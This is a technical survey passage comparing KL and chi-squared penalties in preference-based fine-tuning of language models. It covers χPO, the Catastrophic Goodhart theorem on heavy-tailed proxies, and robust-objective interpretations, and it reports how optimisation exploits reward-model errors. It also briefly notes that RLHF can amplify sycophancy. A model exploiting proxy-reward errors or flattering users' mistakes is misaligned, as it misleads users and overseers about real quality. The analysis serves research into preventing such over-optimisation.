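A KL penalty stays small even when training turns a rare response into a common one. Two papers build on this weakness. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al.) proves that, for bounded rewards and a fixed dataset, a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence avoids over-optimisation with far less data than a KL penalty needs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, meaning it gives extreme scores unusually often, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL penalty.

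### The price of a rare response

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]=\tfrac12\big(\mathcal C^{\pi}-1\big).$$

Here $\mathcal C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, so a chi-squared term directly penalizes the policy for giving responses that the data cover poorly.

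Let $z$ be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The exact solutions under the two penalties are

$$z_{\text{KL}}=e^{(\hat r-a)/\beta},\qquad z_{\chi^2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r-b}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ make the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. One more unit of proxy reward multiplies $z$ by $e^{1/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, but only adds $1/\beta$ to it under the chi-squared penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a response can become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times more likely under KL and at most $1+R/\beta$ times under chi-squared. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

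In the running example, the chi-squared penalty holds C down and drops B altogether.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | A | B | C | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.2 | 0.796 | 0.042 | 0.162 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.959 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.934 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

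The same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength for both penalties, but a larger KL coefficient still does worse than the chi-squared penalty. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.44 also brings C down to about 4%, but it leaves B at 17%. Regret is then 0.10 if C is worthless and 0.56 if C is good, both worse than under the chi-squared policy at $\beta=0.2$. No KL coefficient gets the regret below about 0.086 when C is worthless, because a KL penalty weak enough to remove B is also weak enough to inflate C.

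The last column shows the drawback of this caution. If C really is the best response, the chi-squared policy still gives it very little probability unless $\beta$ is much smaller. At $\beta=0.01$ C gets 51% of the probability, and at $\beta=0.005$ it gets all of it. So a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty can also over-optimise, but in this example only once $\beta$ falls to roughly C's reference probability.

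### An example where every KL coefficient fails

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, four responses and $n$ preference pairs. The reference policy gives $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ the rest of the time. The learner considers only two reward functions, which both give 0.5 to $a_0$ and 0 to $a_3$. The true one gives 1 to $a_1$ and 0 to $a_2$, and the other does the reverse.

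With probability $(1-1/n)^{2n}$, or about 13.5% for large $n$, none of the pairs contains $a_1$ or $a_2$. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No algorithm could find $a_1$ from such data. But $a_0$ makes up half of the reference policy's responses, so it seems fair to expect training to do about as well as always giving $a_0$.

DPO fails this test when $\beta$ is small. With the wrong reward function, it raises the odds of $a_2$ against $a_0$ from $1/n$ to $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$. If $\beta$ is at or below $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.072 for $n=1{,}000$, $a_2$ is at least as likely as $a_0$. The regret against $a_0$ is then about a quarter or more for any large $n$.

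Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), mixes the chi-squared and KL penalties. With $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, its regret against $a_0$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.032$, χPO outputs the worthless $a_2$ 0.8% of the time and has a regret of 0.004, while DPO at the same $\beta$ outputs $a_2$ more than 99.9% of the time, with a regret of 0.50.

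However, DPO's regret on this one-prompt problem is also about $1/\sqrt n$ when $\beta=1/\log n$, which is 0.145 for $n=1{,}000$, so the problem does not rule out a well-chosen KL coefficient. To close this gap, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt in an appendix. There, $a_0$ is worth only $\zeta=\log 2/(2\log n)$, and every other answer is worth nothing. If $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, then $\zeta/\beta$ is at most $\log 2$, so training can at most double the odds of $a_0$, from 1:1 to 2:1. The policy therefore gives a worthless answer to this prompt at least a third of the time.

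The same $\beta$ applies to both prompts. If it is below $1/(2\log n)$, over-optimisation on the original prompt adds at least 1/16 to average regret, and if it is above, under-optimisation on the new prompt adds at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$. The second bound shrinks with more data, but so slowly that it stays above 0.001 until $n$ exceeds $10^{18}$.

The result is about rates, so it is less decisive for datasets of ordinary size. At $n=1{,}000$ the lower bound for large $\beta$ is 0.006, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.03, so the theory does not show that χPO would have lower regret at that size. The result also does not contradict the fast rates for KL-penalised training. Those rates are for regularised regret, and the bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is at least $n^2$ when $\beta \le 1/(2\log n)$.

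A popular fix for DPO, which adds a supervised loss to keep the reference policy's responses likely, also fails on the two-prompt problem. Other researchers derived that loss from a worst-case objective over rewards by swapping the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards. The swap is valid if the set of rewards is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. A set of two rewards is not convex, and the set of rewards that a neural network can express is generally not convex either.

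Practitioners have noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and the same happens in the one-prompt example. The dataset contains only $a_0$ and $a_3$, and at small $\beta$ both become less likely as most of the probability moves to $a_2$.

### Bias and over-optimisation

The proof of Huang and colleagues' guarantee splits regret into two errors, one from too much caution and one from too little. The proof is easiest to follow for a pure chi-squared penalty with a separate reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error, $\hat r-r^*$, over responses from the reference policy. This is the error that preference data can reduce.

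The trained policy may give quite different responses, on which the proxy may be much less accurate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy misjudges a policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence thus measures how well accuracy on the data carries over to a new policy. Write $D_c$ for the comparator's divergence and $\hat D$ for the trained policy's. Since the trained policy has the highest penalised proxy reward of all policies,

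$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{2D_c}+\beta D_c}_{\text{undervaluing the comparator}}\;+\;\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\hat D}-\beta\hat D}_{\text{overvaluing the trained policy}}.$$

Nobody knows $\hat D$ in advance, but the penalty grows faster than the possible error. The right-hand bracket is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ whatever $\hat D$ turns out to be, which leaves

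$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{2D_c}+\underbrace{\beta D_c}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}}_{\text{over-optimisation}}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the trained policy, so the data only has to cover the comparator. A larger $\beta$ increases the bias and reduces the over-optimisation error. The bound is smallest at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{2D_c}$, where it equals $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2D_c}$.

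When C is worthless in the running example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.10. Against "always A", the bound is smallest at $\beta\approx0.12$, where it guarantees a regret of at most 0.16. The actual regret is only about 0.03. The bound is higher because it covers proxy errors anywhere, while the proxy here is right about A and B.

The same argument fails for the KL penalty because a policy can have a very large chi-squared divergence but a modest KL divergence. The KL-trained policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives C 71% of the time. The proxy overstates this policy's advantage over the reference policy by 0.70, but the KL penalty subtracts only 0.28. A chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ would subtract about 2.5, so training would not produce this policy.

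### The guarantee and its conditions

χPO applies this idea without a separate reward model. A pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, as it does with B, and the rearrangement behind DPO fails when that happens. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive. In the running example at $\beta=0.1$, the mixture gives B 1.8% and C 5.3%. The algorithm itself differs from DPO by one line, which replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the loss with

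$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

together with clipping of extreme values. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards lie between 0 and $R$ (with $R\ge1$), and that the learner chooses from $N$ policies. Then, up to constants, χPO satisfies

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi_c}\log(N/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi_c}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(N/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

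with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparator at once. With $\beta$ tuned to a particular comparator, only the square-root term remains. This is the single-policy guarantee that the KL penalty fails to provide.

The theorem also relies on two further assumptions. The first is realisability, which means that the policies the model can express include the exact optimum of the penalised objective under the true reward. The second is that the rewards implied by each policy are bounded, so that the expression above, multiplied by $\beta$, differs by at most $V$ between any two responses to the same prompt. In effect, no policy under consideration may make any response more than about $V/\beta$ times as likely as the reference policy does. A language model does not meet this condition automatically. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version with an explicit reward model, whose bound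 needs only $R$, because it is simple to limit a reward model's output to a fixed range.

The factor $e^{2R}$ is a more serious limitation. It is about 7 for $R=1$ and about 500 million for $R=10$. Because it multiplies the regret bound, the required number of comparisons grows like $e^{4R}$. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees of this kind contain a similar one. When one response is much better than another, nearly every comparison favors it, so we learn little about the size of the gap.

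The Bradley–Terry assumption is also hard to give up. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences need not come from a reward, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee, even with just two candidate preference models.

The best $\beta$ depends on how well the data cover the comparator policy. If that coverage is unknown, setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ still works, but the regret then grows with $\mathcal C^{\pi_c}$ instead of its square root. In the explicit-reward setting, a single value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparators, but it depends on the true values of the policies, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from data. Practitioners therefore have to tune a chi-squared coefficient much as they tune a KL coefficient.

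### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with those in the dataset for 512 posts. The table gives the win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
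| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the two methods tie. When training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, DPO collapses, while χPO loses a few points. χPO is therefore less sensitive to these choices, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to produce a better model than well-tuned DPO.

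The comparison also favours χPO in two ways. At the same $\beta$, χPO stays much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty, and the table does not include DPO with a larger $\beta$. Huang and colleagues found the pure version of χPO unstable in training and searched over four variants of the penalty. In five of the six settings they ended up with one that is stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared. Their theory suggests such variants have similar guarantees with slightly slower rates, but most of the experiment does not test the algorithm in the theorem.

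### Unbounded proxy rewards

Kwa and colleagues set aside the question of data and ask what a KL penalty can do when the proxy is wrong. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus error, and find that the penalty's effect depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every $k>0$. Incomes and stock returns are examples, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

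Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target $M$ and tolerance $\epsilon>0$, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below $\epsilon$. The theorem requires no assumption about how the proxy's error relates to the true reward, and it applies to any language model whose reward depends only on the finished text.

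To build such a policy, take all the responses with a proxy reward above some high threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They contribute at least $c$ to the average. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the reference policy exceeds $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/p(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. For example, let $p(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$. With a threshold of $t=10{,}000$, the policy gives an extreme response one time in 1,000 and gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.02. With a threshold of a million, the divergence is 0.0003. If instead $p(t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10 however high the threshold is.

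The policy behaves exactly like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, so its average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call unlimited proxy reward with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

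The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the KL-penalised solution is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no best policy for training to converge to, and the outcome depends on the details of the optimiser. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would be more likely to grow along with the reward than to shrink to zero.

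A chi-squared penalty blocks this route if the proxy's variance is finite. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000, which keeps growing with the threshold. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the chi-squared divergence can vanish too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and, at order 2, the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. For a class of heavy tails between exponential and power-law, the paper proves that bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also bounds the expected reward. In its experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the held-out reward model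 than KL did.

### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem that favours the KL penalty. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal KL-penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The reason is easiest to see when the normalising constant is finite. The optimal policy then weights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Since the two are independent, the policy's distribution of true reward is the same as if it had been trained on the true reward itself.

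This independence almost certainly fails in practice, which would explain why the gold score falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a version of this problem without extreme scores. If a model's high-scoring answers agree with the user's mistakes more often than its answers in general do, stronger optimisation makes the model more sycophantic, under both a KL penalty and best-of-$n$.

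Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-$n$ with a bounded true reward in *Whether or Where?*. With independent normal errors, choosing among more responses keeps improving the result. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the result eventually falls back to that of a random choice. But if normal errors are largest for bad responses, best-of-$n$ can do worse than random, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad responses with large errors. A proxy that ranks responses well on average can still fail, as in one simulation where its rank accuracy was 0.83.

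### Evidence on reward tails

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

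They also searched directly for inputs that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was very unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the Llama model and raise the average reward by about 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily prevent that. Heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too, so light-tailed scores are evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

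Later tests on real responses gave mostly similar results. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model failed when it was given only the answers, without the questions. Accuracy peaked with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower with 256.

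All of these tests share a limitation, which Gui and colleagues quantify. The top fraction $\delta$ of responses has almost no effect on best-of-$n$ until $n$ is around $1/\delta$, so a sample of $n$ responses cannot show what happens among responses much rarer than 1 in $n$. A sample of 16,000 responses is informative about events with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer responses, as the average probability ratio above $e^{25}$ cited earlier suggests. Finding such responses by sampling from the reference policy could take tens of billions of attempts.

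Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, find that the shape of the tail varies widely between prompts, but they define a heavy tail differently. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and a tail is heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Their analysis favours chi-squared weighting for such prompts and KL-style weighting where high scores are rare. They tested both on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, choosing among up to 1,024 responses. The KL-style rule first gained accuracy and then lost it, while the chi-squared rule avoided the loss but stopped improving early. The running example has the same trade-off, since the chi-squared penalty protects against a worthless C but gives up most of the benefit of a good one.

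### What a bounded reward fixes

A simple reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart* is to bound the proxy, for instance by clipping its scores. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a policy at KL divergence $D$ from the reference policy can change the average reward by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 can then raise the average by at most $0.1R$, so a policy can't get a huge proxy reward while staying very close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but point out that clipping can distort the goal. If a trading system's rewards were clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same reward. A very high bound doesn't help much either. Any model with a finite context window already has a highest possible score, and the problem remains if that score is large enough.

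Bounding the reward does not answer Huang and colleagues' objection, because every reward in their example already lies between 0 and 1. The failure occurs at moderate KL divergences. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta$ at the threshold of 0.072, DPO's policy has a KL divergence of about 3.5 and gives the worthless response half the time. At that divergence, the bound $R\sqrt{D/2}$ is $1.3R$, which is more than the whole range of the reward, so it no longer rules out any loss.

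## The case that a divergence penalty is already a robust objective

A line of work that began outside language models suggests that the KL penalty and the worst-case objective are less opposed than they have seemed so far. Maximising the proxy reward minus a KL penalty gives exactly the same policy as maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of rewards, called an ambiguity set. A chi-squared penalty corresponds to a different set. Anyone who trains with a KL penalty has therefore already chosen an ambiguity set, usually without examining which rewards it contains.

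### From a penalty to an adversary

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then lowers the proxy reward of each response $y$ by a cut $d(y)$. A negative cut is a raise. Without some limit the adversary could make any policy look terrible, so suppose that for each prompt the cuts must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d(y)/\beta}\big]\le1.$$

Because of the exponential, large cuts increase the average disproportionately, though a cut of any given size increases it less when the response is rare under the reference policy. The average is already at its limit of 1 when the adversary changes nothing, so the adversary can cut one reward only by raising another.

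How much can the adversary take from a policy $\pi$? The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\frac{d}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{d/\beta}}{\pi}\right]\le\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/\beta}\big]\le0.$$

The expected cut is therefore at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The adversary can reach that maximum by choosing $d=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the average in the limit is then just the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. So

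$$\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\max_{d}\;\mathbb E_\pi[d],\qquad \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{d}\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-d],$$

where $d$ ranges over all cuts within the limit. Maximising the right-hand equation over policies gives the KL-penalised objective on one side and a max-min problem over rewards on the other. The set of allowed cuts is the same for every policy, although the adversary's best choice within it is not.

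In the running example with $\beta=0.2$, the adversary facing the trained policy lowers the reward for A by 0.057 and for C by 0.557, and raises the reward for B by 0.443. All three responses then have a reward of 0.443.

This levelling is easiest to understand if the adversary moves first. The order makes no difference because expected reward is linear in the policy and the set of allowed cuts is convex. The policy then picks whichever response has the highest remaining reward, so the adversary must make that maximum as low as possible. Leaving any response below that maximum would waste some of the limit, so the adversary brings them all to the same level $c$. The limit $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{(\hat r-c)/\beta}]=1$ then gives $c=\beta\log Z$, which is the maximum of the penalised objective derived earlier.

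### How the equivalence developed

The single-decision version comes from Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. They studied agents with limited capacity to plan, using a KL term to represent the effort of working out a better choice. In their game, the adversary may cut the rewards by any amount but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the cuts. They proved that the adversary's best play makes the rewards equal across options, and took this as an explanation of why such agents randomise, since an agent that commits to one option makes that option worth attacking.

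Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to any convex penalty and to sequential decision problems. They also proved that the penalised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward the adversary chooses. For a KL penalty and a single decision, this second result is weaker than it sounds, because the adversary's reward gives all responses the same value, which makes every policy optimal.

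They also ran an experiment that resembles the problem of a flawed proxy. They trained a simulated pendulum controller on a reward that overrated bad states by about 5 points, added a bonus for randomness in its actions, and then measured the true reward. A moderate bonus gave better results than no bonus, but a large bonus did worse than a moderate one. A simulated running robot showed the same pattern. This fits the theory, but random behaviour could also help for reasons unrelated to an adversary, such as better exploration.

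Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described the set of rewards for the entropy bonus, which encourages a policy to act randomly. They also covered changes in how the environment responds to actions. For these changes, the guarantee applies only if training uses a more pessimistic reward than the one the user cares about, and the robustness appears only when the bonus is fairly large.

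Their set for the entropy bonus makes the policy robust only to rewards higher than the ones it trained on. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) traced this to an additive constant. An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards the uniform policy plus $\beta\log K$, where $K$ is the number of responses. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it tightens the adversary's limit so much that the adversary can only raise rewards. Writing the penalty as a divergence from a reference policy removes the problem.

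Brekelmans and colleagues also supplied the set used above. They showed that in games like Ortega and Lee's, the penalty on the adversary, once suitably normalised, is zero at the adversary's best choice, so a limit on the adversary's choices can replace it. They worked out the sets for a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

The reverse derivation starts from a set of rewards and finds the penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that the penalty is always the largest reduction in expected reward that the set allows. If the set is a ball of radius $\delta$ around the proxy, the penalty is $\delta\|\pi\|$, the radius times the length of the vector of probabilities. This penalty does not depend on the reference policy, so it is the same for "always A" and "always C", although the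 data contain far more information about A.

Their approach is much faster than searching for the worst case, because it computes a known penalty instead. On a five-by-five grid world with uncertain rewards and dynamics, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit search. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, later used the idea to develop learning algorithms that don't need a model of the environment.

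For the KL penalty, Derman, Geist and Mannor give a set in which the adversary may cut each response's reward by at most $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This set changes with the policy, so it can't serve as a fixed ambiguity set. Brekelmans and colleagues give a larger set that contains all of these policy-dependent sets.

### The set behind the chi-squared penalty

For the chi-squared penalty, let $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and let $\bar d$ be the average cut under the reference policy. The inequality $ab\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}a^2+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}b^2$ gives

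$$\mathbb E_\pi[d]-\bar d=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)(d-\bar d)\big]\le\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(d)}{2\beta}.$$

Equality holds when $d-\bar d=\beta(z-1)$. The chi-squared penalty is therefore the largest expected cut available to an adversary who must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(d)}{2\beta}\le0.$$

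The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so this limit depends only on the mean and mean square of the cut, whereas the KL limit depends on every moment because the mean of the exponential does.

At $\beta=0.2$ the adversary now brings A and C to 0.450 but raises B only to 0.270. It does not need to raise B further, because the chi-squared policy never gives B. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same exception to levelling in their examples.

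### Which reward errors each penalty controls

The adversary is imaginary, but the same inequalities apply to the proxy's real errors. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. Then for any policy,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]\le\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big],$$

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]\le\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta)}{2\beta}.$$

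The first term on the right of each line is the penalty that training already subtracts. The rest is an allowance for errors outside the set, and it is zero or less if the true reward is inside it. The penalised proxy value minus this allowance is a lower bound on the policy's true reward.

The world where C is worthless lies outside the KL set. The proxy overstates only C there, by 1, so the average in the KL limit is $0.99+0.01e^{5}$, or 2.47. To include this world, the guarantee must fall by $0.2\log2.47=0.18$, from 0.443 to 0.262. Under the chi-squared penalty, it must fall by only 0.035. The table gives the figures for three values of $\beta$ when C is worthless.

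| Penalty | $\beta$ | Allowance for a worthless C | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| KL | 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The reference policy earns 0.30 in this world, so a guarantee above 0.30 proves that training helped. At $\beta=0.2$, only the chi-squared guarantee is above 0.30, although the KL policy also improved.

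Whether a world falls "outside the set" depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Preferences reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 0.18 to every reward in the worthless-C world moves it into the KL set without changing any preference data. Comparison with the reference policy is therefore the fairer test, because the constant cancels. Only 0.01 of each allowance reflects the proxy's average overestimate. The rest, 0.17 for KL and 0.025 for chi-squared at $\beta=0.2$, arises because the error is concentrated on one rare response.

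The KL penalty does not have this disadvantage when errors are spread more evenly. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, the KL and chi-squared allowances both equal the mean error plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The two allowances differ when large errors are rare. Suppose the proxy overrates a response by 1, and that response is a hundred times rarer than C. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL allowance is 0.116 and the chi-squared allowance is 0.0006.

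The KL penalty controls the trained policy's reward error when the exponential moment of that error, $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$, is bounded. The chi-squared penalty needs only a bounded second moment. The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier have an infinite exponential moment for every $\beta$, so only the chi-squared bound can still give a guarantee, and only if the variance is finite.

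Preference data bound something close to the second moment. The fit depends on the difference in reward between two independent draws from the reference policy. For one prompt, the average squared error in that difference is

$$\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)\big)^2\Big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta).$$

Maximum likelihood controls the error in the predicted choice probabilities. When rewards are bounded, this also bounds the variance, though the bound includes the factor exponential in the reward range discussed earlier. This gives one precise meaning to Huang and colleagues' claim that the chi-squared divergence quantifies uncertainty better than KL does, because chi-squared measures distance in a way that matches the error the data can bound.

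Even if the error's variance is bounded, a bound on its exponential moment must account for the response where the error could be largest. With $n$ pairs, the data may not reveal an error of 1 on a response whose probability is about $1/n$. The exponential moment is then about $1+e^{1/\beta}/n$, which stays moderate only if $\beta$ is at least about $1/\log n$. Below that threshold, the KL allowance grows quickly. DPO fails at the same kind of threshold in the four-response example of Huang and colleagues. The chi-squared allowance is about $1/(2\beta n)$, so $\beta$ can fall almost as fast as $1/n$ before the allowance becomes large.

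### The limits of the equivalence

The equivalence is exact, but it does not make the KL penalty a good robust objective. A robust objective is useful if its set of possible rewards contains the true reward and not much else. The form of the penalty and $\beta$ determine the KL set, which nobody chose with that goal in mind. Practitioners usually tune $\beta$ for performance.

In the running example, the set is wrong in both directions. The adversary chooses the world where A, B and C are equally good. Among 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 468 compare A with B, and A wins about 62% of them, which is more than five standard deviations from the even split expected if the two were equally good. So training guards against a world that the data have already ruled out. The data cannot rule out the world where C is worthless, but the set covers it only after a deduction of 0.18.

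Collecting more data doesn't help by itself. The adversary levels the rewards at every $\beta$, so in the worst case the proxy's reward differences are pure error, whether it was trained on a thousand comparisons or a million. A smaller $\beta$ only raises the common level, from 0.37 at $\beta=0.5$ to 0.57 at $\beta=0.1$. Someone has to adjust $\beta$ to account for the amount of data, as the theory for the chi-squared penalty recommends.

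A fixed penalty is also different from a fixed radius. Under the chi-squared limit, the adversary may choose cuts with any variance, however large, provided it raises the average reward enough to pay for them. A fixed radius would instead cap the standard deviation of the cuts at some $\delta$. If the average cut must also be zero or less, the largest expected cut becomes

$$\delta\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

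which grows with the square root of the divergence. The two objectives give the same policy only if $\beta=\delta/\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, evaluated at the policy that training eventually produces. In the example, the adversary's cuts have a standard deviation of 0.17 at $\beta=0.2$ and 0.09 at $\beta=0.1$. The proxy's actual error has one of about 0.10 if C is worthless, and matching it takes a $\beta$ of about 0.11. A different proxy would need a different value, even with the same radius.

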